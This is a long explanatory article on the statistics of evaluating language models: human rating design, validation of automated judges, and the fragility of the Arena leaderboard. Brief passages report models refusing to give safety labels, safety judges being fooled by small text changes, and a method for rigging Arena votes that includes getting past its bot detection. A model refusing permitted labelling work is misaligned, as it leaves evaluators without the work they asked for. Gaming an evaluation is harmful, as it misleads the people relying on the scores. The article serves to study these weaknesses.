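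To plan a study, evaluators can choose the smallest difference that matters to them and divide it by 2.8, which gives the standard error they need for 80% power. For a difference of 0.2, they need a standard error of 0.071. This takes at least 20 raters, even with unlimited prompts. With 1,000 prompts rated once each, it takes 91 raters, who would each judge about 11 pairs of answers. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about four times as many prompts and raters.

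Many published evaluations have been far smaller than this. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) examined 117 comparisons between a new model and its best competitor, from 41 papers at a major 2019 conference. Of these comparisons, 69% used 100 items or fewer, and only 18% used more than 200. With the variances in the example, a study of 100 prompts with three ratings each would detect a difference of 0.2 only 29% of the time, even without leanings.

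Recent studies vary widely in size. GDPval has 220 tasks, and Malaviya and colleagues used 100 pairs of answers per comparison. The HUMAINE trial of GPT-5.6 had nearly 2,900 conversations from more than 2,000 people, so no one person's preferences could have much influence. Public voting platforms collect many more votes, though their top rankings can still be fragile. Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks* that most researchers settle for one to five raters per item.

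### When prompts or raters repeat

Five ratings of the same pair of answers are not independent, because an unusual prompt affects all five. The usual formula for a standard error treats them as independent, so in the study with 200 prompts it would give 0.063 instead of 0.089.

Clustered standard errors correct for such repetition, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends them for tests of language models. The analyst first calculates how far each rating is from the study's average. If one prompt's five ratings are each 1 point above the average, the ordinary formula squares each difference and adds 5 × 1² = 5 to the total, while the clustered formula sums the differences before squaring and adds 5² = 25. If a prompt's ratings fall on both sides of the average, their differences partly cancel before squaring. Dividing the total for all prompts by the squared number of ratings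 gives the variance of the average.

In GDPval, the standard error of a model's win rate depends heavily on how often comparisons on the same task agree. The benchmark has 1,980 comparisons, nine for each of 220 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of them. If all the comparisons were independent, the standard error would be 1.1 percentage points. If the nine comparisons on a task always had the same result, there would in effect be only 220 comparisons, and the standard error would be 3.4 points. The true standard error lies between these two values.

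Different prompts can also belong to one cluster. Ten questions about the same news article test much the same ability, and 1,000 prompts written from 50 templates may provide little more information than 50 unrelated prompts.

Ratings also cluster by rater. When each rater judges many prompts and each prompt has several raters, the analyst can calculate the variance once with clusters of prompts and once with clusters of raters, add the two, and subtract the ordinary variance, which the sum counts twice. With only five raters, this method has too few clusters and tends to underestimate the error, so the remedy is to hire more raters.

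### When one rating is not enough

Evaluators still need more than one rating of the same answer for some purposes, such as estimating agreement between raters. They can estimate it from a random subset of the answers. In a study of 1,000 prompts, for example, a second person could rate the answers to a random 100 of them, which would add about a tenth to the cost of rating.

Finding ambiguous items takes more ratings per item. If half of all raters would pass an answer and half would fail it, two raters will still agree half the time, which hides the ambiguity. Three raters will all agree 25% of the time, and five will all agree about 6% of the time.

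Measuring the spread of opinion takes even more ratings. Suppose 60% of people find a joke offensive. With five ratings, the standard error of the estimated share is 22 percentage points, so the study could hardly distinguish a divided public from a nearly unanimous one. With 20 ratings, the standard error falls to 11 points.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn et al., 2025) used simulations to study the trade-off between rating more items and collecting more ratings per item. The researchers fitted their simulator to datasets of human labels, such as whether a comment was toxic. They then simulated two models. Model A chose labels in the same proportions as people, while model B's proportions contained random errors. The researchers varied the total number of ratings from 100 to 50,000 and the number per item from 1 to 500 to see which combinations made A's advantage over B statistically significant.

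The number of ratings needed depended mostly on the metric used to score the models. Accuracy is based only on whether a model's most common label matches people's most common label, while total variation measures how far apart the proportions of each label are. If 60% of people and 90% of a model's responses call a comment toxic, the model's label counts as a match under accuracy. The total variation is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, because the "toxic" and "not toxic" proportions each differ by 0.3. The table gives the smallest total number of ratings that was enough when model B had a moderate error, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that total.

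| Labels | Accuracy: total / per item | Total variation: total / per item |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 / 1 | 1,000 / 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 / 1 | 500 / 80 |
| Offensive comments | 2,500 / 2 | 1,000 / 140 |
| Job-related tweets, 5 categories | 250 / 1 | 250 / 40 |
| Job-related tweets, 12 categories | 500 / 100 | 250 / 240 |

Korn and Welty, who worked on the study, conclude that one to five raters per item are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. The results support this for measuring the spread of opinion, but for measuring accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best in four of the five cases.

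The numbers in the table are unsuitable for a real evaluation, even one that measures the spread of opinion. A total of 1,000 ratings with 120 on each comment covers only about eight comments, which is too few to represent toxic language, and the last row covers a single tweet. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the strongest significance, the best number of ratings per item for total variation fell to between 1 and 8. Their simulated models also gave as many responses per item as the people did, so part of the benefit of more ratings per item may come from the extra model responses. They acknowledge that they have not tested the results on newly collected ratings. The simulation also concerns models that predict people's labels, not comparisons of the quality of two answers.

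Homan, Korn and colleagues note in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that researchers usually estimate a model's reliability from a few responses per prompt at most. If five people rate the same pair of answers, an answer that is unusually good by chance affects all five ratings. If each person rates a newly generated pair, this chance variation averages out, but evaluators can no longer tell whether the ratings differ because raters disagree or because the answers vary.

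### Stable rankings in translation

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these choices on real ratings. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, including a human translation for each language. Three translators rated every translation. The researchers simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often a repeat of a study would confirm the direction of every significant difference found in the first.

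Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per translation than with two ratings per translation on half as many documents, as the variance formula predicts when documents differ a lot. How the researchers assigned translators mattered even more. English–German rankings were about twice as stable when one translator rated all the systems' versions of a document as when translations were assigned without restriction. Using the same translator cancels differences in severity, as in the study by Freitag and colleagues. It also cancels differences in taste, since a translator who dislikes a certain style in legal texts applies that dislike to every system.

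Dividing the work equally among translators made the German rankings more stable but the Chinese rankings less stable. The researchers suspect that the Chinese raters disagreed too much about individual documents. Rescaling each translator's scores to the same average and spread helped most when the design was poor, for instance when some translators had done most of the work.

These recommendations are based on ratings by experienced professionals, and crowd workers may need more ratings per item. The simulated studies also drew on the same small pool of translators, so they cannot show what would happen if another laboratory hired its own translators.

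### Repeating published evaluations

Anya Belz led ReproHum, a project in which laboratories in several countries tried to repeat published human evaluations. The first obstacle was finding repeatable studies. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, started with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and kept 116 after excluding those that were unsuitable, too expensive or dependent on specialists such as doctors. They wrote to each paper's authors, and 39% replied. Some no longer had the files because they had finished their degrees and moved on. Only 13% of the papers were practical to repeat and had enough information available, and five of the six experiments the team chose had flaws.

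A companion paper, *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), estimates that outsiders could repeat 5% of human evaluations from public information, and about 20% with the original researchers' help. Belz and colleagues found problems including reporting mistakes, script errors and researchers intervening by hand during an experiment.

Reporting has since improved, according to *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), but researchers still often leave out raters' training, their pay and how well they agreed, especially when the task is to evaluate a model. The study used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labeling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025.

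ReproHum eventually settled for standardizing experiments before repeating them, with two laboratories per experiment where possible. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports 14 repeats by the project's partners, and *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight more. Across these 22 repeats, 116 of 154 pairwise rankings (75%) held, compared with about half expected by chance. Eleven of the repeats kept every ranking. The count includes pairs of systems that were almost equal in the original study, and there is no reason to expect those pairs to keep their order.

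Six of the experiments show how much the results varied.

| What raters judged | Raters in each repeat | Rankings that held |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning | 180 and 180 | 6 of 6 and 6 of 6 |
| Fluency of generated text | 96 and 90 | 2 of 4 and 2 of 4 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 4 and 4 | 12 of 21 and 18 of 21 |
| Coverage of fact-checking explanations | 3 and 3 | 3 of 3 and 1 of 3 |
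| Fluency of scientific definitions | 2 and 2 | 3 of 3 and 3 of 3 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 1 of 3 |

Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) say results differ because each study samples different items or raters, and because some experiments are poorly run. Sampling could plausibly explain the differing results for the meeting summaries, since each repeat had only four raters and ten summaries per system. In the original test for factual errors, two raters agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three systems contained errors. In the repeat, with two other raters, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the systems no longer differed clearly.

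Across the project, experiments with more raters generally had closer scores, but they also differed in other ways. Results for complicated tasks, such as counting errors, tended to reproduce poorly. In one experiment, scores differed greatly between studies even though more than 130 people counted contradicted facts in each.

Having 90 raters was also not enough for the fluency comparison in the second row, where the two repeats agreed with each other more than with the original. In *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024), one of the laboratories tried a wider range of participants, asked the same participants again later, and changed the definition of fluency. It concluded that the original study had collected too few ratings and that the task itself might be ambiguous, a problem that hiring more people doesn't solve.

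Scores were often less stable than rankings. In one experiment, five people rated the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. The original averages were 4.71 for a new system, 4.08 for an older one and 4.95 for human writers. In the 2025 repeat they were 3.85, 3.14 and 4.38. The order was the same, but a company that required an average of at least 4 would have approved both systems after the first study and neither after the second. It is safer to have the same raters score the new model and the current one, and to base the decision on the difference.

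## Using human ratings to validate automated judges

Researchers usually compare an automated judge's ratings with human ratings on a sample of answers, then let the judge grade the whole benchmark if the two agree closely enough. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) describes evaluators who use a judge only if this agreement exceeds a threshold they set in advance.

The sample of human ratings is often small because experts are expensive. Unell and colleagues cite a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. With only 30 answers, a correlation of 0.7 between the judge's scores and the human ratings has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.45 to 0.85, which covers both poor judges and good ones. With 100 answers, the interval is still 0.58 to 0.79.

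One method estimates an automated judge's agreement with people more accurately on the same budget by choosing which answers people rate. Several other language models first grade all the answers. The method then draws 20 random samples and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them across all the answers. This reduced the error in the estimate by an average of 18.7% compared with a single random sample. The method does not check whether the human ratings are correct.

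Some researchers replace the fixed threshold with a comparison to human performance. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians independently checked 159 answers against written criteria. The researchers scored each physician against the other two, and a fourth physician settled those two's disagreements. The researchers accepted the automated judge if its score was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the score's 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average. The rule sensibly allows for the difficulty of the task, but a smaller sample widens the interval and so makes the second condition easier to meet. All 159 answers came from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the result may not apply to models that write differently.

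### How noise hides a good judge

Noise in either set of ratings lowers the correlation between them. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge reliability × human reliability)

The true correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings is the one evaluators would find if neither contained noise. With a true correlation of 0.9, a judge reliability of 0.95 and a reliability of 0.5 for a single human rater, the observed correlation would be 0.9 × √(0.95 × 0.5), or about 0.62. Averaging several people's ratings increases the reliability of the human ratings, which raises the observed correlation.

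| People rating each answer | Human reliability | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Researchers who required a correlation of at least 0.7 would reject this judge if one person rated each answer and accept it if two did. A worse judge, with a true correlation of 0.7, would reach 0.65 against the average rating of nine people and appear better than the good judge does against one person's ratings. Correlations from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers also report how reliable their human ratings were.

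Evaluators can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the human ratings' reliability. This assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, which is often doubtful.

### How shared errors favor a bad judge

In the earlier example, raters reward confident wording as well as quality. If so many people rated each answer that the noise disappeared, a judge that measured quality perfectly would correlate at 0.71 with the raters' average, while a judge that rewarded both exactly as the raters do would correlate at 1. The usual procedure would select the second judge, which would then favor confident wording in the answers it graded. Correcting for noise would not prevent this, because the averages would no longer contain any.

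Human raters and automated judges may also be measuring different things. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that tested judges on SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries described in the first section. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. One paper had its judge score each summary alone from 1 to 3, using a new definition that included spelling and punctuation. Another used scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 100, and a third did not define fluency. SummEval has also been public since 2020, so a newer model may have been trained on its ratings, which could inflate the agreement.

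### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a judge is good enough to replace a person, which a correlation or an agreement rate does not establish. The judge passes if it matches a group of raters about as well as the group's members match one another.

1. At least three people label a sample of answers, usually 50 to 100, and the judge labels the same sample.
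2. The evaluators set one person's labels aside. For each answer, they count how many of the remaining people chose the judge's label and how many chose the absent person's label.
3. They calculate how often the judge matched the remaining people at least as well as the absent person did, and the reverse. Ties count for both.
4. They test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus an allowance, which reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
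5. They repeat this for every person and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three physicians label 100 answers. With the first physician set aside, the judge does at least as well as that physician on 80 answers, and the physician does at least as well as the judge on 85. The physician's lead of 0.05 is significantly less than the expert allowance of 0.2, so the judge wins this round. The lead would not be significantly less than the crowd workers' allowance of 0.1, so the judge would lose under that allowance. A judge that passes can therefore be slightly worse than the people it replaces, by a margin the evaluators chose to accept.

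Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. With a simple prompt, no model passed on SummEval as a whole, although most passed on coherence and relevance when the researchers tested each quality separately. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on questions about color but had trouble with shape.

Low agreement among human raters makes the test unreliable. If the remaining raters contradict each other, chance largely determines whether the judge or the excluded rater matches them better, and even a good judge may fail. Weak raters can also let a mediocre judge pass because they are easy to beat. Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting how well the raters agreed and, when agreement is low, using more answers and an allowance below 0.1.

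The test also requires the same people to label all the answers, which is rare in crowd work. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor by an overlapping team, removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per answer, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth, so if human agreement is 0.6, disagreement may rise from 0.4 to 0.44.

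This allowance is too generous when human raters barely agree. A judge that answers at random agrees with nobody beyond chance, so only one of the three pairs of labels still agrees beyond chance, and overall agreement falls to about a third of its starting value. If agreement starts at 0.6, it drops by 0.4, far more than the test permits, but if it starts at 0.1, it drops by only about 0.07, which is within the permitted 0.09. In simulations, random judges began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is under 0.2.

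The test covered 18 recent models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 if each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, but no judge passed on every dataset.

### Results depend on the task and the raters

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, found similar variation using JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items. They gave 11 models the instructions the human raters had received, where available. The table shows some results for GPT-4o and an estimate of how well one person matched the combined human ratings.

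| What was rated | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Generated recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English–German translation, 2020 | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Validating GPT-4o on recipes would not have justified trusting it on safety. The models failed on safety partly because their restrictions sometimes led them to refuse or to give an explanation instead of a label. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced such responses with random labels.

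On tasks with graded scores, all the models matched non-experts' ratings better than experts' ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features that models also pick up, but they call this speculative. The expert and non-expert ratings also covered different tasks, which could explain some of the gap. The models matched human ratings less well on machine-written text than on human-written text, which is a problem because judges usually grade machine-written text.

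ClinConsensus offers a cleaner comparison because two groups of physicians judged the same answers. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-5.1, prompted to grade strictly, had an agreement score of 0.779 with the mostly junior group and 0.738 with the senior group, where 1 is complete agreement. A judge the team developed scored 0.844 and 0.808. Every judge they tested agreed more with the junior group, so the choice of physicians changes the validation result even when the answers and criteria stay the same.

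### When a judge matches physicians

HealthBench's automated grader, GPT-4.1, scored 0.709 against physicians' judgments on the same kind of scale. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, it agreed with physicians roughly as well as they agreed with one another. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj et al., 2026) replaced GPT-4.1 with Google's Gemma-4-31B, which anyone can download. In a separate test, in which judges chose between pairs of medical answers, Gemma matched clinicians' choices slightly better than an individual clinician did.

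Automated judges do not always reach physicians' level. On 52 HealthBench conversations, Hisada and colleagues found that English-language graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674, while the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.728.

A judge may often be wrong even if it agrees with physicians more than they agree with one another. Suppose physicians share a convention about what counts as an adequate warning. Each physician applies it correctly 87% of the time, a judge does so 92% of the time, and all their mistakes are independent. Two physicians will then agree in about 77% of cases, as in HealthBench, and the judge will agree with a physician in about 81%. These rates would be the same whether the convention was always right or was wrong in a fifth of cases.

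| | Convention always right | Convention wrong in 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Two physicians agree | 77% | 77% |
| Judge agrees with a physician | 81% | 81% |
| Physician is right | 87% | 72% |
| Judge is right | 92% | 75% |
| A perfect judge would agree with a physician | 87% | 72% |

In both columns the judge is right more often than any single physician, because it makes fewer slips. But the 81% agreement is consistent with the judge being right either 92% or 75% of the time. In the second column, a judge that was always right would agree with physicians less often than they agree with each other, so it would fail a test that required it to match that rate.

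Comparing a judge with adjudicated labels reduces the problem of slips, though adjudicators may follow the same convention. In Hisada and colleagues' Japanese test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.824 against labels that physicians had settled after disagreeing. The two original physicians scored 0.756 against each other, and 0.858 and 0.898 against the settled labels, though they had an advantage in the second comparison because their own labels helped determine the settled ones. Claude's total scores for answers also averaged 0.19 lower than the physicians' settled scores, and this strictness could matter if a model had to reach a minimum score.

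The choice of cases can also make a judge look better than it is. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues report that Gemma's kappa with the clinicians was 0.583 on the 576 pairs of answers where all the clinicians agreed. On all 1,325 pairs with at least two reviews, it was 0.361, still higher than the 0.309 for an individual clinician measured against the same colleagues. The first figure leaves out most of the hard cases, which a judge also has to grade in practice.

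Gemma's advantage did not hold on pairs that included an answer by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where its kappa was 0.270, compared with 0.319 for clinicians, although there were only 133 such pairs. Only three of the 1,325 pairs contained an answer from the new medical models that the researchers wanted the judge to evaluate. The most capable judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the clinicians' unanimous choice 66% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemma.

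### When models agree with one another

Comparing automated judges with each other is cheaper than hiring people, but two models can agree because they learned the same habits from similar training data. Mao (2026) tested this in an astronomy pilot, reported in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*. Programs generated research questions from older papers, and raters read the abstracts of later papers to decide whether astronomers had answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it without resolving it, or ignored it.

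Two human readers, one of them a professional annotation team, and five models labeled the same 90 questions. The human readers had a kappa of only 0.17 with each other. Two frontier models from different companies, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a kappa of 0.60 with each other, but each had a kappa of only 0.21 with the annotation team. Across all five models, kappa with the team ranged from 0.17 to 0.26. An evaluator who checked only whether the frontier models agreed would have thought the labels far more reliable than the human comparison suggests.

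The models' agreement is not evidence that they are right and the people wrong, although that is possible. The human comparison is also weak, since the other reader was not an expert and was the author of some of the work being tested. Two astronomers might have agreed more. Mao blames the labels, which left too much room for interpretation about when a question counts as answered, and proposes requiring a minimum level of agreement between people before testing a judge against them.

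Two models can also agree because both leave part of the scale almost unused. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had a kappa of 0.71, the highest in the study, partly because both almost never chose "answered". Checking how often a judge uses each label would reveal this.

Mao also used two checks that do not depend on human agreement. When GPT-4.1 received the evidence for a different question, the share of questions it considered at least partly addressed fell from 74% to 20%. The model was therefore responding to the evidence, but it still judged a fifth of the questions at least partly addressed by irrelevant papers. When Mao replaced the label names with neutral codes and kept the definitions, the model's kappa with its own earlier labels was only 0.57, so its decisions had depended partly on the names.

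### When to trust a judge over people

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers adopted automated judges before establishing their validity. Besides flaws in human ratings, they cite evidence that judges apply their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the instructions, and that they favor answers from related models. In one study they cite, small changes to the text led some safety judges to classify up to 100% of harmful answers as harmless. A judge can agree with people on a random sample and still fail on such answers, which are especially likely to appear if developers train a model to score well with the judge.

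These are good reasons to test judges more thoroughly, but they do not show that people would do better. One of Omar and colleagues' datasets, a set of small photographs, had correct labels that did not depend on the raters being tested. On this dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person. Eight of them passed the replacement test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Across the other tasks, replacing one person's label with a passing judge's label often increased agreement among the three labels. Photographs of cats and trucks are much easier to label than medical advice, but the photograph result shows that a judge can rate better than a person and that a test based on human labels can detect this.

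The case for using an automated judge is stronger when the available human raters are inconsistent or unlikely to notice errors. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers missed some factual errors. A judge that found most of those errors would agree poorly with the workers but be more useful. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that judges could be valuable, for example by handling long interactive evaluations or sparing people from reading traumatic material.

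Combining automated judges can help if they make different mistakes. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) collected five human ratings for each of about 30,000 possible replies in long conversations. Individual judges matched these ratings poorly, but combining judges improved the correlation by about 30%. However, a combination fitted to human ratings can also learn the raters' shared biases.

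When a task is too hard for human raters to judge reliably, evaluators need a reference that does not come from the raters' opinions. They could, for example, give both the judge and the raters the planted-error test described earlier. If the judge catches 45 of 50 wrong doses and the physicians catch 30, its low agreement with the physicians is no reason to reject it for that task. The test should also include correct doses, because a judge that flagged every answer would catch all 50 errors.

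## Judging a public voting leaderboard

Arena is the best-known public leaderboard for language models, and anyone with a web browser can vote on it. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and a total of over 82 million votes. Even with that many votes, voters can miss errors and developers can choose which versions of their models to enter.

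### From a blind vote to a score

A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Votes from people who already know the names do not count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Simple win rates would favor models that faced weak opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry model, described earlier, to all the votes, which lets it compare models that were never paired. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, the odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should win about 69% of votes against C. Because each model has only one score, this prediction can fail if C is good at exactly the things A does badly.

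Arena reports the scores on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If P is the share of votes that the stronger model wins, the conversion is:

gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that in March 2026 the first model on the leaderboard had a 58% win rate against the twentieth. People would therefore have chosen almost evenly between the answers of two models nineteen places apart. The win rate corresponds to a rating gap of about 56 points, calculated as 400 × log₁₀(0.58 / 0.42).

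### How many votes a close race needs

Distinguishing a 51% win rate from 50% requires a margin of error of one percentage point. At the usual 95% confidence level, that means 1.96 × √(0.25 / n) = 0.01, where n is the number of votes between the two models, so n is about 9,600. Even with that many votes, a true win rate of 51% would reach statistical significance only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 19,600 votes.

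The next table applies the same calculation to score gaps on the leaderboard. All but the last row use scores for the week of November 16–22, 2026, from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Models compared | Gap in points | Expected win rate | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th and 10th | 2 | 50.3% | 116,000 |
| 1st and 2nd | 7 | 51% | 9,600 |
| 1st and 3rd | 14 | 52% | 2,400 |
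| 1st and joint 18th | 37 | 55% | 340 |
| 1st and 20th, March 2026 | 56 | 58% | 150 |

Most pairs of models on Arena have only tens to hundreds of direct votes, according to Hays and colleagues. Votes against other opponents also help estimate both models' scores, which makes the ranking more precise, but still not precise enough to order the top models with confidence. In early September 2026, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505 ± 4 points from 72,099 votes.

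Since November 2025, Arena has shown this uncertainty as a "rank spread" beside each model's place. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. In the September example, Fable 5's interval ran from 1502 to 1512 and Opus 4.6's from 1501 to 1509, so either could have been first.

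The rank spread is conservative, so it can count two models as tied when one has a statistically significant lead. Suppose two models are 8 points apart and each has an interval of plus or minus 5. The intervals overlap, so Arena treats the models as tied. But if the errors are independent, the margin on the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, which is smaller than the 8-point lead. News reports usually make the opposite mistake by quoting the plain rank, which never shows a tie.

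### Careless and hostile votes

Arena's voters are unpaid, and some of them may click on an answer without reading it. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took 55,000 published votes on 64 models and assumed they were all sincere. They then replaced some of them with random votes in one experiment, and with votes favoring a particular model in another, to simulate cheating by its developer.

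| Model | Original place | With 10% random votes | With 10% hostile votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 41 | 29 |

The random votes did not move models in a consistent direction. Llama 2 13B fell two places when 5% of votes were random and rose five when 10% were. Noise would have this effect on closely ranked models. Hostile votes all push in the same direction. If 10% of the votes on a model always favor it, a true win rate of 50% becomes 55%, which raises its rating by about 35 points. In November 2026, the gap between first and eighteenth place was slightly larger than that.

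Cheating on that scale would take thousands of votes, and the cheater has to recognize which anonymous answers come from the target model. A developer can do this by calculating how likely its own model would be to produce each answer. Zhao and colleagues' version of this test recognized 91% to 100% of the target model's answers and wrongly attributed 10% to 13% of other models' answers to it. In October 2024, they also sent 100 automated prompts to the live site, voting "tie" each time to avoid distorting the results, and got past its bot detection. They did not test whether the site's other defenses, including daily limits and a check for unusual voting patterns, would have caught a long campaign. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless or hostile.

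Removing people who disagree with everyone else would not solve the problem, because on open questions such as how to improve the education system, a careless vote looks the same as a sincere one. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science students compare answers to such questions. The students had clear criteria and unlimited time, but their chance-corrected agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27.

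### When two votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues at MIT and IBM Research looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to move one version of GPT-4 out of first place and another into it, The Decoder reports in *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In those two votes, the original leader had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

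Upsets like these affect a Bradley-Terry score most because the method adjusts scores according to how far each result differs from its prediction. If a language model is expected to beat an opponent 90% of the time, a loss counts 0.9 against it, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent.

| Source of votes | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
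| Chatbot Arena, automated judges | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with follow-ups, was far more stable even though it had the fewest votes. Huang and colleagues credit the questions and the use of expert raters instead of the public. Both could help, since clear questions leave less room for personal taste and experts make fewer odd choices. But a model with a large lead is hard to displace whoever votes, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

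Removing two votes was enough to change the leader on Chatbot Arena, but the researchers had searched for the votes whose removal would matter most. Losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The top two models were practically tied, as confidence intervals also show, which is a good reason not to treat first place as a meaningful distinction. In historical NBA data, removing 17 of 109,892 games was likewise enough to change the top team.

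### Choosing the best of many variants

Chance errors can also become a systematic advantage if a developer enters many versions of a model and publishes only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that a few large companies had tested models extensively in private. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the board.

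After 3,000 votes, a variant's score has a standard error of about 6 points. Even if the 27 variants had been identical, their scores would have differed by chance, and the highest would have been about 13 points too high on average. That is nearly as large as the 14-point gap between first and third place in November 2026.

Arena replied that the advantage is small and temporary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the figure above, and said that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. The gain does shrink. If the winning variant gets another 3,000 votes and all 6,000 count, a head start of 13 points falls to about 6. However, companies announce their models' rankings at launch, when the error is largest. Real variants also differ, so private testing helps a company find a version that people truly prefer, which Arena considers a benefit of the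 service.

Singh and colleagues also submitted identical copies of a model and got different scores. Arena pointed out that the scores, 1069 ± 27 and 1054 with a margin of about 20, were well within each other's margin of error. These points do not really conflict. The difference was ordinary noise, but a company that can discard the lower score can use that noise to report a higher one.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data, Google 19.2%, and fully open-source models only 8.9%. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the total. Most of this dispute is about what counts as open. Singh and colleagues counted models with downloadable weights separately, at 29.7%, and the two groups together come to 38.6%. The large shares that went to OpenAI and Google are harder to dismiss. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better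 experience, and that large companies often have several of them.

Access to the data could matter because developers can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard is a test that uses 500 fixed prompts from Arena and an automated judge. The result suggests that a model can learn to do well on the kinds of prompts that Arena's users write, though, as Arena points out, it does not show how far the model would have risen in the live ranking.

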